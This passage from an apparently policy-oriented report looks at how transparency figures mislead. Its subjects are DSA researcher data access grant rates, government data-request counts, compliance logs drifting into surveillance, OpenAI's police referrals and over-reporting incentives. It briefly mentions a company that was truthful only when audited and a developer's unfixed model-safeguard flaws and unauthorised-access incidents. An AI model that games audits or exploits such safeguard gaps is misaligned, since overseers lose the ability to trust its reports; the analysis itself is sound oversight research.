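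The second route works as follows, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator, and a legal briefing on Mondaq:

1. The researcher checks whether public data would be enough.
2. The researcher applies to the coordinator at home or in the country where the platform has its EU base, which for most large platforms is Ireland. A home coordinator only gives an opinion, and the platform's coordinator decides.
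3. The coordinator checks seven conditions. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose funding, be able to protect the data, need the data requested, study systemic risk in the EU and promise to publish the results free of charge.
4. If the researcher passes, the coordinator sends the platform a "reasoned request", which obliges it to provide the data.
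5. The platform can challenge the request in court or ask for changes, and the two sides can go to mediation.
6. The researcher signs an agreement and receives access, which can end at any time if the researcher breaks its terms.

A regulator could record a request as granted at step 3, 4 or 6. A researcher who passes step 3 may still have no data months later.

The application portal opened on 28 October 2025. By 19 May 2026 the coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a record of a conference talk by Katrin Weller, reports that they had still approved none in September. Some applications may still have been under review, because coordinators go through several rounds of questions before they consider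 approval. There may also be fewer than 49 research projects, since a team that wants to compare five platforms must file five applications.

Goanta and Iamnitchi made one of the early refusals public in *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). They had asked for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator refused them on 19 February, after about 80 working days. The application failed five of the seven conditions, including proof that they were researchers. They work full time at universities, but their documents were not in a language the regulator accepts.

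Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this, but they applied before much of the official guidance existed. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start, and they ask researchers not to apply unless they are fully prepared. The advice is sensible, but if other researchers follow it, the grant rate will rise without any more teams getting data.

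### Two platforms with opposite approval rates

On the public data route, the platform decides who qualifies. The DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory's *DSA40 Data Access Tracker* collects researchers' accounts of how their applications went. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the tracker showed X had rejected about three quarters of applications and TikTok had approved about three quarters. Reporting is voluntary, and researchers with a grievance may be more likely to report, but it is hard to see why this would produce opposite results for the two platforms.

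The difference in approvals is probably real, but it is a poor guide to which platform is easier to study. Goanta and Iamnitchi call TikTok's research interface "mysteriously incomplete and buggy". Bruns notes that researchers have repeatedly found gaps in the data platforms provide by comparing it with data they collected in other ways. Some platforms have also rejected applications for reasons the DSA does not allow.

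A platform can accept applications without making clear what access it offers. In late 2025, Democracy Reporting International (2025) found that LinkedIn's application form did not specify which interface approved researchers would use. The only public LinkedIn interface built to comply with regulation gave users access to their own data, so researchers could not use it to study what other people post.

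### The decision against X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA. Restricting researchers' access to data was one of three breaches, alongside misleading blue checkmarks and poor transparency about advertising. The Commission objected that X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, for example with automated tools, and that its application process created unnecessary obstacles.

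X and its owner, Elon Musk, have each asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to join the cases on their side (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The Commission replied the next day that it was ready to defend the fine in court (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The decision covers only public data, so even if the Commission wins, it will not settle how quickly or fully a platform must answer a coordinator's request for internal data.

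OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties under these rules, after the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The duties include data access but apply to ChatGPT's search function, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. Researchers and OpenAI may therefore disagree about where a search ends and an ordinary conversation begins. If OpenAI treats requests for data on conversations as outside the law, it could leave them out of its count of refusals.

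### What platforms had already closed

Researchers had more access to some platforms before the DSA than they do now. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025) traces how four platforms changed their rules between 2018 and 2024. In 2021, Twitter let approved academics collect up to 10 million posts a month. It ended that programme in 2023, after Musk bought the company, and researchers then had to pay $5,000 a month for one million posts. Reddit began charging $0.24 per 1,000 data requests, or about $12,000 for a project that makes 50 million requests a year. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for tracking public posts, in August 2024.

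Burnat and Davidson also graded 19 large services against eight provisions of Article 40. Two researchers separately read each service's documents and related reports, agreed on 78% of the grades and settled the rest by discussion. A "compliant" grade was worth 100 points, and a policy that contradicted the law was worth minus 25. The eight social media services averaged 32%, the two search engines 45% and the two app stores 12%. No service met the study's own standard for good access, which included the same prices for researchers as for commercial customers.

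X scores about 16 out of 100 and TikTok about 13 when the point values are applied to the study's grades for individual platforms. The two platforms therefore had almost the same score when researchers examined their rules, even though their approval rates in the tracker were opposite. The two sources cover different years and measure different things, so both could be right, but a reader who saw only the approval rates would form a much better impression of TikTok.

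The scores also have weaknesses. The study period ended ten months before the route to internal data opened, so some low grades are for a procedure that did not exist yet. Reddit was not subject to Article 40 until its designation in August 2026. Some labels also match the law only loosely. For example, the study grades the transparency of a platform's application process under Article 40(8), which sets the conditions for researchers.

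Burnat and Davidson's broader claim is that platforms restrict access as they come to rely more on AI, a pattern they call the "accountability paradox". The evidence that AI was the reason is much weaker than the evidence that access shrank. It consists of eight pairs of events in which an AI launch and a new restriction came within six months of each other. Large platforms launch AI features so often that almost any restriction will fall near one, so these pairs are weak evidence. One pair also looks wrong, because it links the end of X's free data access in February 2023 to the AI assistant Grok, which launched nine months later, in November.

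### Rebuilding 27 of 30

The invented regulator's grant rate of 90% could be accurate and still describe a system in which most researchers get nothing. Suppose that 100 research teams needed company data that year, and that this is what happened to them:

| Outcome | Teams |
|---|---|
| Gave up before applying | 35 |
| Applied, but the company ruled them ineligible | 15 |
| Applied, then withdrew after months of correspondence | 12 |
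| Still waiting at the end of the year | 8 |
| Refused | 3 |
| Granted | 27 |

The company counts only the last two rows, which gives 27 of 30, or 90%. It can defend each omission, because an ineligible team never made a valid request, a withdrawn request needs no decision, and a pending one has no result yet. But 65 teams applied, and the company had granted access to 42% of them by the end of the year.

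Some of the 27 access grants may also have been of little use. If nine teams received data too incomplete to use and four received it after their funding had run out, only 14 received usable data in time. That is 22% of the teams that applied and 14% of those that needed data.

| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Granted, of requests the company decided | 27/30 | 90% |
| Granted, of all applications | 27/65 | 42% |
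| Usable data in time, of all applications | 14/65 | 22% |
| Usable data in time, of all teams that needed it | 14/100 | 14% |

The company could raise the first rate without helping anyone. Stricter eligibility rules would move likely refusals into the second row of the outcome table, and slow replies would move them into the third. If all three refused teams had withdrawn first, the published rate would have been 100%. In their audit simulation, Burnat and Davidson keep a separate account of the people a report leaves out, because a company can improve the visible part of its record by narrowing what the report covers.

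Regulators should ask for the outcome of every application filed in a given year and update the figures until every application has a result. In the example, the eight pending requests could bring the final grant rate to between 42% and 54%. A median waiting time would help too, though it wouldn't show the longest delays.

Teams that never apply are harder to count because they leave no record with the company. Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) asked researchers how many applications they planned to make and what obstacles they expected. A follow-up survey could show how many of them applied and why the others did not.

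Even a complete grant rate would not show whether refusals were justified. A company that refuses half its applicants may have received many careless applications. Somebody independent would have to reread a sample of the refusals to find out.

Partial grants of access to AI models create the same problem. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal access for its November assessment but cancelled one of the planned checks midway. A count of auditors' requests would probably record this as one granted request.

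### When a company's reasons hold

Companies that refuse or limit access usually cite user privacy, system security or trade secrets. Burnat and Davidson are sceptical of the privacy justification because all four platforms they studied share more data with commercial partners than with researchers. Bruns's notes contain the same complaint that platforms call their data too sensitive for researchers while selling it to paying customers.

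This is a good argument about public posts, since a platform that sells a large collection of them to an AI developer can hardly claim that a university would violate users' privacy by reading them. It is weaker for private messages or users' complaints, which a commercial customer may not be able to buy either. Academic access can also put privacy at risk, as when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. So it makes sense to ask whether the company sells the same data to others, and whether the researcher could answer the research question with less revealing data or in a secure environment.

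Security is a strong reason to withhold anything that would give an attacker a working method, such as an unfixed way around a model's safeguards. That reason is much weaker once the developer has fixed the flaw. Security also seems unlikely to justify hiding the number of requests a company has refused. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to keep data from people who might pass it to a competitor, but Article 40 already requires researchers to be independent of commercial interests.

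Under the DSA, a platform that receives a reasoned request for internal data has 15 days to ask for changes. It can ask only on the grounds that it lacks the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides whether to change the request. Privacy is not a separate ground for objecting, because the coordinator has already checked how the researcher will protect the data.

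This procedure could eventually produce a better indicator than the grant rate. If coordinators published how often each platform objected and how often they accepted its objections, readers could see which platforms habitually gave poor reasons. A platform could still improve its figure by objecting less, but then researchers would get their data sooner.

### Requests from police and other authorities

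AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic now publish counts of government requests for user data, as telephone and internet companies have done for years. These counts are likely to grow, but growth alone is weak evidence that authorities are watching people more closely.

Suppose an AI company receives 200 requests in one year and 360 in the next, while its users increase from 100 million to 200 million. Requests rise by 80%, but requests per million users fall from 2 to 1.8. If the user count had stayed the same, the rise might mean that detectives had discovered how useful chat records are as evidence. It could also come from better counting, for example if the company had opened a portal for police and begun to record requests that used to go to customer support.

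To separate these explanations, readers need the number of users in each country, the number of accounts affected and a note of any change in method. The number of accounts matters because one request can cover a single person or thousands.

The share of requests that a company grants is no easier to interpret. A high share could mean that the police send careful, lawful requests or that the company's lawyers approve everything without scrutiny. None of these figures includes cases that a company refers to the police on its own initiative, because nobody requested the data.

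### What wide bands hide

Because some government requests are secret, companies may publish only a rough count of them. One example in the United States is the National Security Letter, a demand for records about a person, such as the name and address behind an account. The FBI issues most of these letters and usually forbids the company to discuss them. Companies may publish how many they receive only in bands of 250, 500 or 1,000.

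A company that reports "0–249" may have received any number of letters from zero to 249. Its count could rise from five one year to 240 the next without changing its report, while one extra letter could move another company up a band. The uncertainty grows when readers add companies' figures together. If 20 companies each report 0–249, their combined total could be anything from zero to 4,980.

*An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (Bellon, Haller and colleagues, 2025) tested how much outsiders could still learn. It found usable figures from 41 US companies, 13 of which said they had never received a letter. Most of the others reported the lowest band. AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon received the most letters, up to 1,000 to 2,000 a year each. Apple and Google were the only other companies to report above the lowest band.

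The researchers then compared the companies' bands with the government's yearly total. The total was higher than the sum of the companies' upper limits, which means many letters must have gone to companies outside the sample. After 2013, the midpoints of the bands rose and fell roughly in line with the government's figures (correlation 0.77). This is mildly reassuring, but the correlation rests on only about nine yearly figures and cannot show that either source is complete.

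Bellon and colleagues found an error by comparing two official reports that count the "requests for information" within the letters, such as the separate email addresses or account numbers that the FBI asks about. For 2021, one report gave 39,214 and the other 31,825. Nobody had publicly pointed out the difference until the researchers told the intelligence director's office, which confirmed that the lower figure was correct. The 2020 figure was 24,225, so the error made a 31% rise look like 62%. The researchers also found that the 2019 figures gave 19,601 instead of 19,061, apparently because somebody had swapped two digits.

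The count also depends heavily on the unit chosen. Since 2015 the FBI has made an average of 3.8 requests for information per person targeted, and the ratio has varied from year to year. A rise in requests can therefore mean that the FBI is asking about more people or making more requests about each person.

A company can publish a letter once the secrecy order ends, but companies have released only 0.3% of the letters issued between 2015 and 2020. Even so, Bellon and colleagues noticed that the file numbers on the released letters increase over time, apparently in sequence. They rise faster than the official count of letters. The FBI may have prepared some letters that it never sent, but the intelligence director's office did not comment on the gap.

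Reporting in bands protects investigations, since a small company might reveal a particular case by publishing an exact count. But nobody could have found the 2021 error of 7,389 requests from the companies' bands, because most companies report only that they received between zero and a few hundred letters. Researchers found it because two offices had published exact totals for the same thing. Governments could make similar checks possible for AI by publishing how many requests they send to AI companies each year, in the same unit the companies use.

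## How records kept for compliance come to be used for surveillance

A government agency can obtain only the data that a company still holds. Companies often comply with requests for it: OpenAI did so for 62 of the 75 government requests for users' content that it received in the second half of 2025. Companies already keep such data for billing, product development and other reasons, and safety laws add another. A company that has to count incidents must log what its systems and their users do in order to detect them. It must also keep the logs for some time, because incidents are often discovered late. Anthropic found its fourth case of unauthorised access only because it still had transcripts from January when it looked again in August.

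Once a company has paid to collect log data, using it for a second purpose costs little. When the EU AI Act's postponed duties apply, providers of high-risk systems will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the logs must also identify the staff who checked the results. This rule exists to prove that a human took part, but a manager could use the same entries to count how many matches each employee checked in an hour.

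### Function creep

Legal scholars and sociologists call this kind of change function creep. In *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defines it as a change in a data system's proper activity that transforms the system almost imperceptibly and is therefore open to dispute. Under this definition, the objection is that the system became something different before anyone could argue about it, so a new use alone isn't function creep.

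Function creep can happen openly, through legislation. The EU began operating Eurodac, a database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, in 2003 to work out which country should handle each claim. A 2013 law let police search it for suspects in serious crimes.

Governments sometimes need no new law to use records for a new purpose. Singapore's government promised in 2020 to use data from its TraceTogether app only to trace people exposed to COVID-19. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that existing law let police obtain the data, and that they had done so in a murder investigation. Parliament then restricted police use to seven categories of serious crime.

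The Singapore case is the more relevant warning for AI companies, because a court may not respect a company's promise to use its logs only for safety. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing it over copyright wanted them as evidence. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

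### How record-keeping changes the work it records

In the early 1990s the American scholar Philip Agre argued that computers seldom record work as they find it. An organisation first rearranges the work so that a computer can follow it, a process he called capture. In 2025 Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, in *Accountability Capture*, extended the idea to records that organisations keep so that others can hold them to account. Agre's five phases would look roughly like this at an invented developer that must log how its staff use a powerful internal model:

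1. **Analysis.** The company divides the use of the model into units that a computer can record, such as sessions, requests and approvals.
2. **Articulation.** It decides how the units fit together. Every session belongs to a named employee and a project, and some requests need an approval first.
3. **Imposition.** It makes staff work this way, by issuing a policy and by closing every other route to the model.
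4. **Instrumentation.** Software records each step, and staff start to adjust their work to what it records.
5. **Elaboration.** The company stores and analyses the records, merges them with others and revises the rules.

Surveillance drift usually becomes visible in the fifth phase, when someone merges the session log with performance reviews. It becomes possible in the second phase, when the company attaches a name to every session. The company has a good reason to do this, because it needs names to investigate who approved a dangerous request, even though it doesn't need them to report a yearly total of incidents.

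Chappidi and colleagues call the wider effect accountability capture, meaning that required records reshape an organisation's work and its people's behaviour. Some of this is the purpose of the law. A developer that starts requiring approvals because it must record them may well become safer.

### What 100 practitioners reported

To find out how this works in practice, Chappidi and colleagues surveyed people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. They recruited 400 professionals with software development experience through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They then invited those who said they had worked with algorithmic systems to answer the full survey, stopping when they had 100 responses. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had five years' experience or less.

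| Response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Organisation automatically records information about its system | 87% |
| Records serve to monitor or improve the system's performance | 74% |
| Records serve to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| Organisation records information about users | 41% |
| Records serve legal or regulatory compliance | 31% |
| Employees have tried to resist or evade record-keeping | 23% |
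| Possible re-use of the data is a concern | 18% |

The 47% figure is good evidence that records about algorithms are often also records about employees. It doesn't measure drift, because an employer that meant to monitor staff from the start would give the same answer as one that began with safety logs and later used them for monitoring. Fewer than a third of respondents named legal compliance as a purpose, which means many of these records did not come from regulation.

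Chappidi and colleagues take the low concern about re-use as a sign that organisations may not be informed enough to think critically about their records. That is plausible, given how many of them already use records to monitor staff. But some respondents may have worked in places with strict controls, or have seen nothing wrong with the practice.

One of the 23 respondents who reported resistance described people making "mass changes to information so that it fits their KPI requirements" and reversing them after the audit. KPIs, or key performance indicators, are the targets against which managers judge staff. These employees falsified data for the audit, whereas the company in Burnat and Davidson's simulation told the truth only when the auditor was checking. Monitoring had given the employees a reason to game the records, and the false data misled both the auditor and anyone relying on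 the audit for safety.

Other respondents described employees who became less active or "depressed and less focused", and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling".

Still, of the 58 respondents who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 called the changes good. In their written answers, seven mentioned better compliance, five employee wellbeing, four efficiency and one fairness. One said that colleagues "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant". The employees they were describing might have viewed the changes less favourably.

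The percentages are rough because the survey sampled only 100 volunteers from an online panel, and they provide little evidence about the handful of companies that build frontier models. The survey does show that both the benefits and the evasion occur in ordinary workplaces.

### The account OpenAI did not report

Chatbot companies hold far more intimate records about users than most employers hold about staff. In August 2025 Al-Sibai reported for the news site Futurism that OpenAI was scanning ChatGPT conversations for plans to harm others. OpenAI's policy, which infuriated many users, was to send such conversations to human reviewers, who could refer an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" to the police.

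Six months later OpenAI faced the opposite complaint. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, notes that OpenAI had suspended her account in June 2025, after automated systems flagged conversations about gun violence, but contacted the police only after the shooting. Employees had discussed whether to alert the authorities, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026).

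OpenAI says the conversations fell below its threshold. O'Leary (2026), a vice president at the company, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that its reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning". In lawsuits filed later, the plaintiffs claim that staff recommended alerting the police and that the company's global affairs team overruled them, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI denies this. British Columbia has also sued in California over the failure to warn, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

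Both sides agree that OpenAI detected the account, so more scanning would not have changed what it knew in June 2025. They disagree about the decision that followed. Monitoring did fail later, when the attacker opened a second account that OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

O'Leary promised changes to both stages. OpenAI had already made its criteria more flexible, so reviewers could refer a user who had not named a target, a method and a time. It would have referred the account under the new criteria. The company also promised to get better at recognising banned users who return and to review the thresholds of its automated detection.

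These changes may be right, but one terrible case cannot show where the threshold should be. Judging that also requires knowing how many users wrote similar things in 2025 and hurt nobody, and OpenAI hasn't published this number.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*) and no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*). The looser criteria alone could have caused a large rise. Regular reports are due from early 2027, and they would be more useful if they included the number of referrals that led police to find a real danger.

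### Canada's proposed rules

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. According to its *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, the bill would require a chatbot service to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to hurt someone, and direct the user to human help. A new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP, the national police. Companies would also have to describe any protocol for alerting the police and disclose how often they do so, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026). The number of police referrals would then become a compliance indicator.

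The bill is not yet law. A parliamentary committee was still hearing witnesses in early December, when *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026) raised the many issues the bill leaves to later regulations.

The government says the bill would not require services to monitor all harmful content proactively. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, an advocacy group, disagrees in the Epoch Times. He argues that a company can't interrupt every dangerous conversation without examining the harmless ones too, and that heavy penalties will push companies to send the police false alarms. Administrative penalties could reach $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and fines for prosecuted offences $20 million or 5%.

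Neilson is right that the duty to interrupt requires automated checks on every conversation, but a program could run those checks without storing anything, since a chatbot already processes each message to answer it and the program could look for threats at the same time. Storage becomes hard to avoid when the company must prove to an inspector that it interrupted the right conversations, or count the cases it sent to the police.

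His fear of false alarms is harder to assess. The government says the bill provides for guidelines on notifying the police, not a fixed duty with a fine for failing to report. Lawsuits like those over Tumbler Ridge may put more pressure on companies than the bill does. Publishing the number of referrals could add to that pressure, since a company that wants to look vigilant can raise its number by referring weaker cases, each of which would send someone's private conversations to the police.

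### Child-abuse reports

US law already requires companies to report apparent child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs, but it doesn't require them to search for it. OpenAI's reports increased greatly in one year.

| | January to June 2024 | January to June 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 947 | 75,027 | 79 times |
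| Pieces of content reported | 3,252 | 74,559 | 23 times |

Much of the difference between the two rates of increase comes from how content was grouped into reports. The average report covered more than three pieces of content in 2024 but only about one in 2025. OpenAI says that it may send several reports about the same user or content, and that supplemental reports count towards the total.

User growth explains another part. In August 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had about four times as many weekly users as a year earlier, which would reduce the increase in reported content to roughly sixfold per user. The company also attributed the rise to new features for uploading images and to investment in its capacity to review reports. *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* cautions that changes in automated moderation or in the criteria for reporting can also produce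 more reports. More people may also have tried to misuse the product, and the totals cannot be used to determine how much each cause contributed.

In May 2024 Congress raised the maximum fine for a large company's first failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000, and added child sex trafficking and online enticement to what companies must report. It also extended how long they must preserve reported material from 90 days to a year. The extension addressed investigators' long-standing complaint that evidence disappeared before they could use it, but companies now hold very sensitive records for four times as long.

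In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, the vast majority from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images while scanning data for training its models. Amazon did not say where the images came from, so NCMEC could do almost nothing with the reports. Amazon said it had deliberately set its scan to flag too much rather than too little. Over-flagging is sensible for keeping abuse images out of a training set, but it makes the total nearly useless as a measure of abuse.

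### Suspicious activity reports and "crying wolf"

Banks have the longest experience with reporting their own customers. Since 1996, US banks have had to file a "suspicious activity report" when they suspect a transaction involves crime, and they must not tell the customer. In the 2023 financial year, banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports.

The economist Előd Takáts explained in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) why more reports can mean less information. In his model, a bank monitors transactions but is never certain which are criminal. The government fines the bank if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering. The bank can report a transaction or stay silent, but it cannot fully convey how suspicious the transaction is. As the fine rises, the bank reports weaker and weaker cases, until investigators can no longer tell which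 reports matter.

Suppose a report costs a bank $50 to prepare. The bank reports a transaction whenever q × F is more than $50, where q is the chance that the transaction is criminal and F is the fine for failing to report a criminal one. It has 100 very suspicious transactions (30% criminal), 900 mildly suspicious ones (2%) and 9,000 slightly unusual ones (0.1%). Investigators have time to check 100 reports and must pick them at random.

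| Fine for silence | Bank reports if q is above | Reports | Crimes among them | Crimes found in 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5% | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| $10,000 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 48 | About 5 |
| $100,000 | 0.05% | 10,000 | 57 | Fewer than 1 |

The highest fine leads to reports of all 57 crimes, but they are hard to find among the reports of 9,943 innocent transactions. Those innocent transactions also enter a government database, compared with 70 under the lowest fine.

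Takáts suggests lower fines, or a fee for each report. With a fine of $10,000 and a fee of $950, a report would cost the bank $1,000 in total, and it would again report only the 100 most suspicious transactions. Removing the fine altogether would leave the bank little reason to monitor anything.

Takáts found support for the model in US data. After Congress tightened the rules in 2001, fines and reports increased while prosecutions for money laundering fell. This fits the model, but federal investigators also moved to counter-terrorism in those years, which could have reduced prosecutions on its own. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions and found that law enforcement followed up a median of 4% of their reports. Banks would like to file fewer reports, so the group had an interest in a low figure.

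There is also decent evidence against the model's most pessimistic conclusion. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used banks' reports in their investigations between 2015 and 2018. Agents can search the database without contacting the bank, so the 4% figure understates how often the reports are useful. In Italy, Mario Gara and colleagues found that banks filed more reports after an inspection and that the increase was not confined to weak reports. Unlike those in the invented example, real reports also contain a written account of the suspicion, which helps investigators sort them.

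A weak report is more valuable when it is searchable, because investigators can later use it for purposes that nobody had in mind when the bank filed it. Congress originally wanted bank records for criminal, tax and regulatory investigations, and in 2001 it added intelligence work against international terrorism. Searchability is therefore the strongest argument that over-reporting does little harm to investigators, but also a reason to worry about function creep.

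Like the banks in Takáts's model, AI companies have more to fear from failing to report than from reporting wrongly. A company that stays silent before a shooting faces lawsuits and public anger, while a user it wrongly refers may never find out why the police came. But an AI company can send the conversation itself rather than just a yes or no, which makes false alarms easier for police to dismiss and more intrusive for the people concerned.

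### When monitoring is justified

A referral by OpenAI probably protected a woman in Florida whose former boyfriend, aged 25, had told ChatGPT that he would kill her by the end of the month. OpenAI alerted the FBI, and in May 2026 federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites USA Today, says that an officer who read the messages saw signs of rehearsal and planning, not vague venting. The woman had screenshots of his harassment. He pleaded guilty in August to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

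According to 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), the man had told ChatGPT that she did not know about the threats. Without the referral, she might have learned of them too late. According to the same article, such monitoring may also lead people who fear being reported to stop talking about violent thoughts at all, including people who would have accepted help. OpenAI tries to limit this effect by not referring users who threaten only themselves.

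So a blanket objection to monitoring is hard to defend. A more useful standard asks about each use of the records separately. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, explains that a state search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. It also describes a law as overbroad if it captures conduct unrelated to its purpose, and as grossly disproportionate if its effects are far too severe for that purpose. These rules bind governments rather than companies, but they can be adapted into a test for safety records:

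- **Purpose:** Did the company state a specific purpose before it collected the data, and does this use serve that purpose?
- **Necessity:** Would a less revealing record, or a shorter period of storage, do the job?
- **Proportion:** Does the likely benefit justify the harm, including the harm to people whom the system flags by mistake?

The Florida referral passes fairly easily because OpenAI had announced the purpose, the police could not have assessed the threat without the messages, and a woman's life was at stake. Using an incident log to find slow workers fails the first question, even if managers might find it useful.

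It is hardest to judge whether scanning as a whole is proportionate, because serious threats are rare. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning serious violence. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 900 dangerous users and about 100,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the people whose conversations reviewers read have done nothing wrong. If the reviewers confirm all 900 dangerous users and clear 99% of the harmless ones, the company still refers about 1,000 harmless people to the police.

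A visit from the police can be frightening and may do lasting damage, even when it ends well. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google had flagged photographs that a father had taken of his young son for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that users can appeal its enforcement decisions. Police who have already read a user's conversation will still know what it said, even if an appeal restores the account.

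### When the cure for gaming is more data

A regulator that distrusts a company's figures will want the raw data behind them. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) proposes that large employers report where they use robots and how this changes people's work. Liu accepts that employers may game these indicators, and concludes that this "argues for auditable telemetry" (automatic data that an outsider can check), along with third-party verification and regular changes to thresholds.

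Liu describes a warehouse that would report workers' hours for each type of task, with access controls and aggregation to protect individuals. At a site with 200 pickers, the total hours for picking reveal little about any one of them. But if only one person handles damaged goods on the night shift, the total for that task is that person's hours. Statistical methods can reduce what a published figure reveals, but the employer still holds the detailed telemetry it used to calculate the total.

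Chappidi and colleagues describe how such monitoring can escalate. Some employers began to check office attendance by counting entry-card swipes. Employees responded with "coffee badging", which means swiping in, staying briefly and going home. Amazon then required visits to last at least two hours, and enforcing such a rule requires tracking when people leave as well as when they arrive. Gaming the first measure led to closer monitoring, and employees can still game the new one by spending two idle hours in the building.

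Keeping less data also has drawbacks. A police force in South Wales used face recognition on crowds and, to protect privacy, deleted images of people the system did not match to a watchlist. Chappidi and colleagues note that this made it harder to assess whether the system treated different groups fairly. An AI developer that deleted its logs after a week would expose its staff and users to less surveillance, but it would destroy evidence of any incident it took more than a week to discover.

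Some remedies for gaming don't require any new information about users or employees. These include minimum sample sizes and secret audit dates, each of which defeated one gaming strategy in Burnat and Davidson's simulation. Other remedies do require more information, such as tamper-resistant logs of individual actions and event records detailed enough to recalculate earlier years' figures under a new definition. The necessity test gives regulators a reason to try minimum sample sizes and secret audit dates before demanding these logs and records.

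When an investigation needs names, a company can store them separately from the rest of the log, let only its incident team see them, and delete them after a fixed period. Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that bar using such records to monitor workers. A regulator could check this by asking for a list of who opened the log and why. That list would also be a record about employees, but it would be small and mostly about the people who opened the log.

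## Protecting privacy in reports and published counts

A company or regulator can protect privacy at four stages: when it collects records, when someone reports an incident, when an analyst calculates a figure, and when an official publishes that figure. Earlier safeguards protect privacy best but also destroy the most evidence. For example, if a company never records a name, no hacker can steal it from the company and no court can order the company to hand it over.

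### Collecting less

Data minimisation means collecting only what a stated purpose requires. An annex to *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), a Court of Appeal judgment on police face recognition, sets out how the UK's 1998 data protection law stated this principle. Data had to be "adequate, relevant and not excessive" for its purpose, and organisations could keep it only as long as that purpose required.

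A developer that logs how its staff use a powerful internal model could apply these rules to each part of the log separately. This example is invented, and its periods are illustrative.

| Part of the log | Purpose | Who may open it | Deleted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actions, with times | Detecting incidents | Safety team | 2 years |
| Text of each session | Finding the cause of an incident | Incident team | 6 months |
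| Key that links code numbers to employees | Interviewing the people involved | Two incident managers together | 6 months |
| Employees' typing speed and idle time | None | Nobody | Never collected |

A regulator could ask for the list of who opened each part and compare it with the number of investigations. If the company investigated 12 incidents but managers opened the employee key 400 times, they were probably using it for something else.

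Deletion dates are the hardest part to get right. Under this timetable, Anthropic would have deleted the transcript of its January incident before it found the case in August. But that transcript came from a test, and transcripts of automated tests usually contain little or no personal information. A developer can keep them for years with almost no effect on anyone's privacy, and apply the short deletion periods only to conversations with users and staff.

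Regulators can also start with records that contain few personal details. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish records about a system, such as risk assessments and test plans, from records that the system produces as it runs. Records about a system rarely expose users, but they mostly describe what should happen. If a regulator never looked at the logs, a company could easily satisfy it by only appearing to comply.

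### Confidential reporting in aviation

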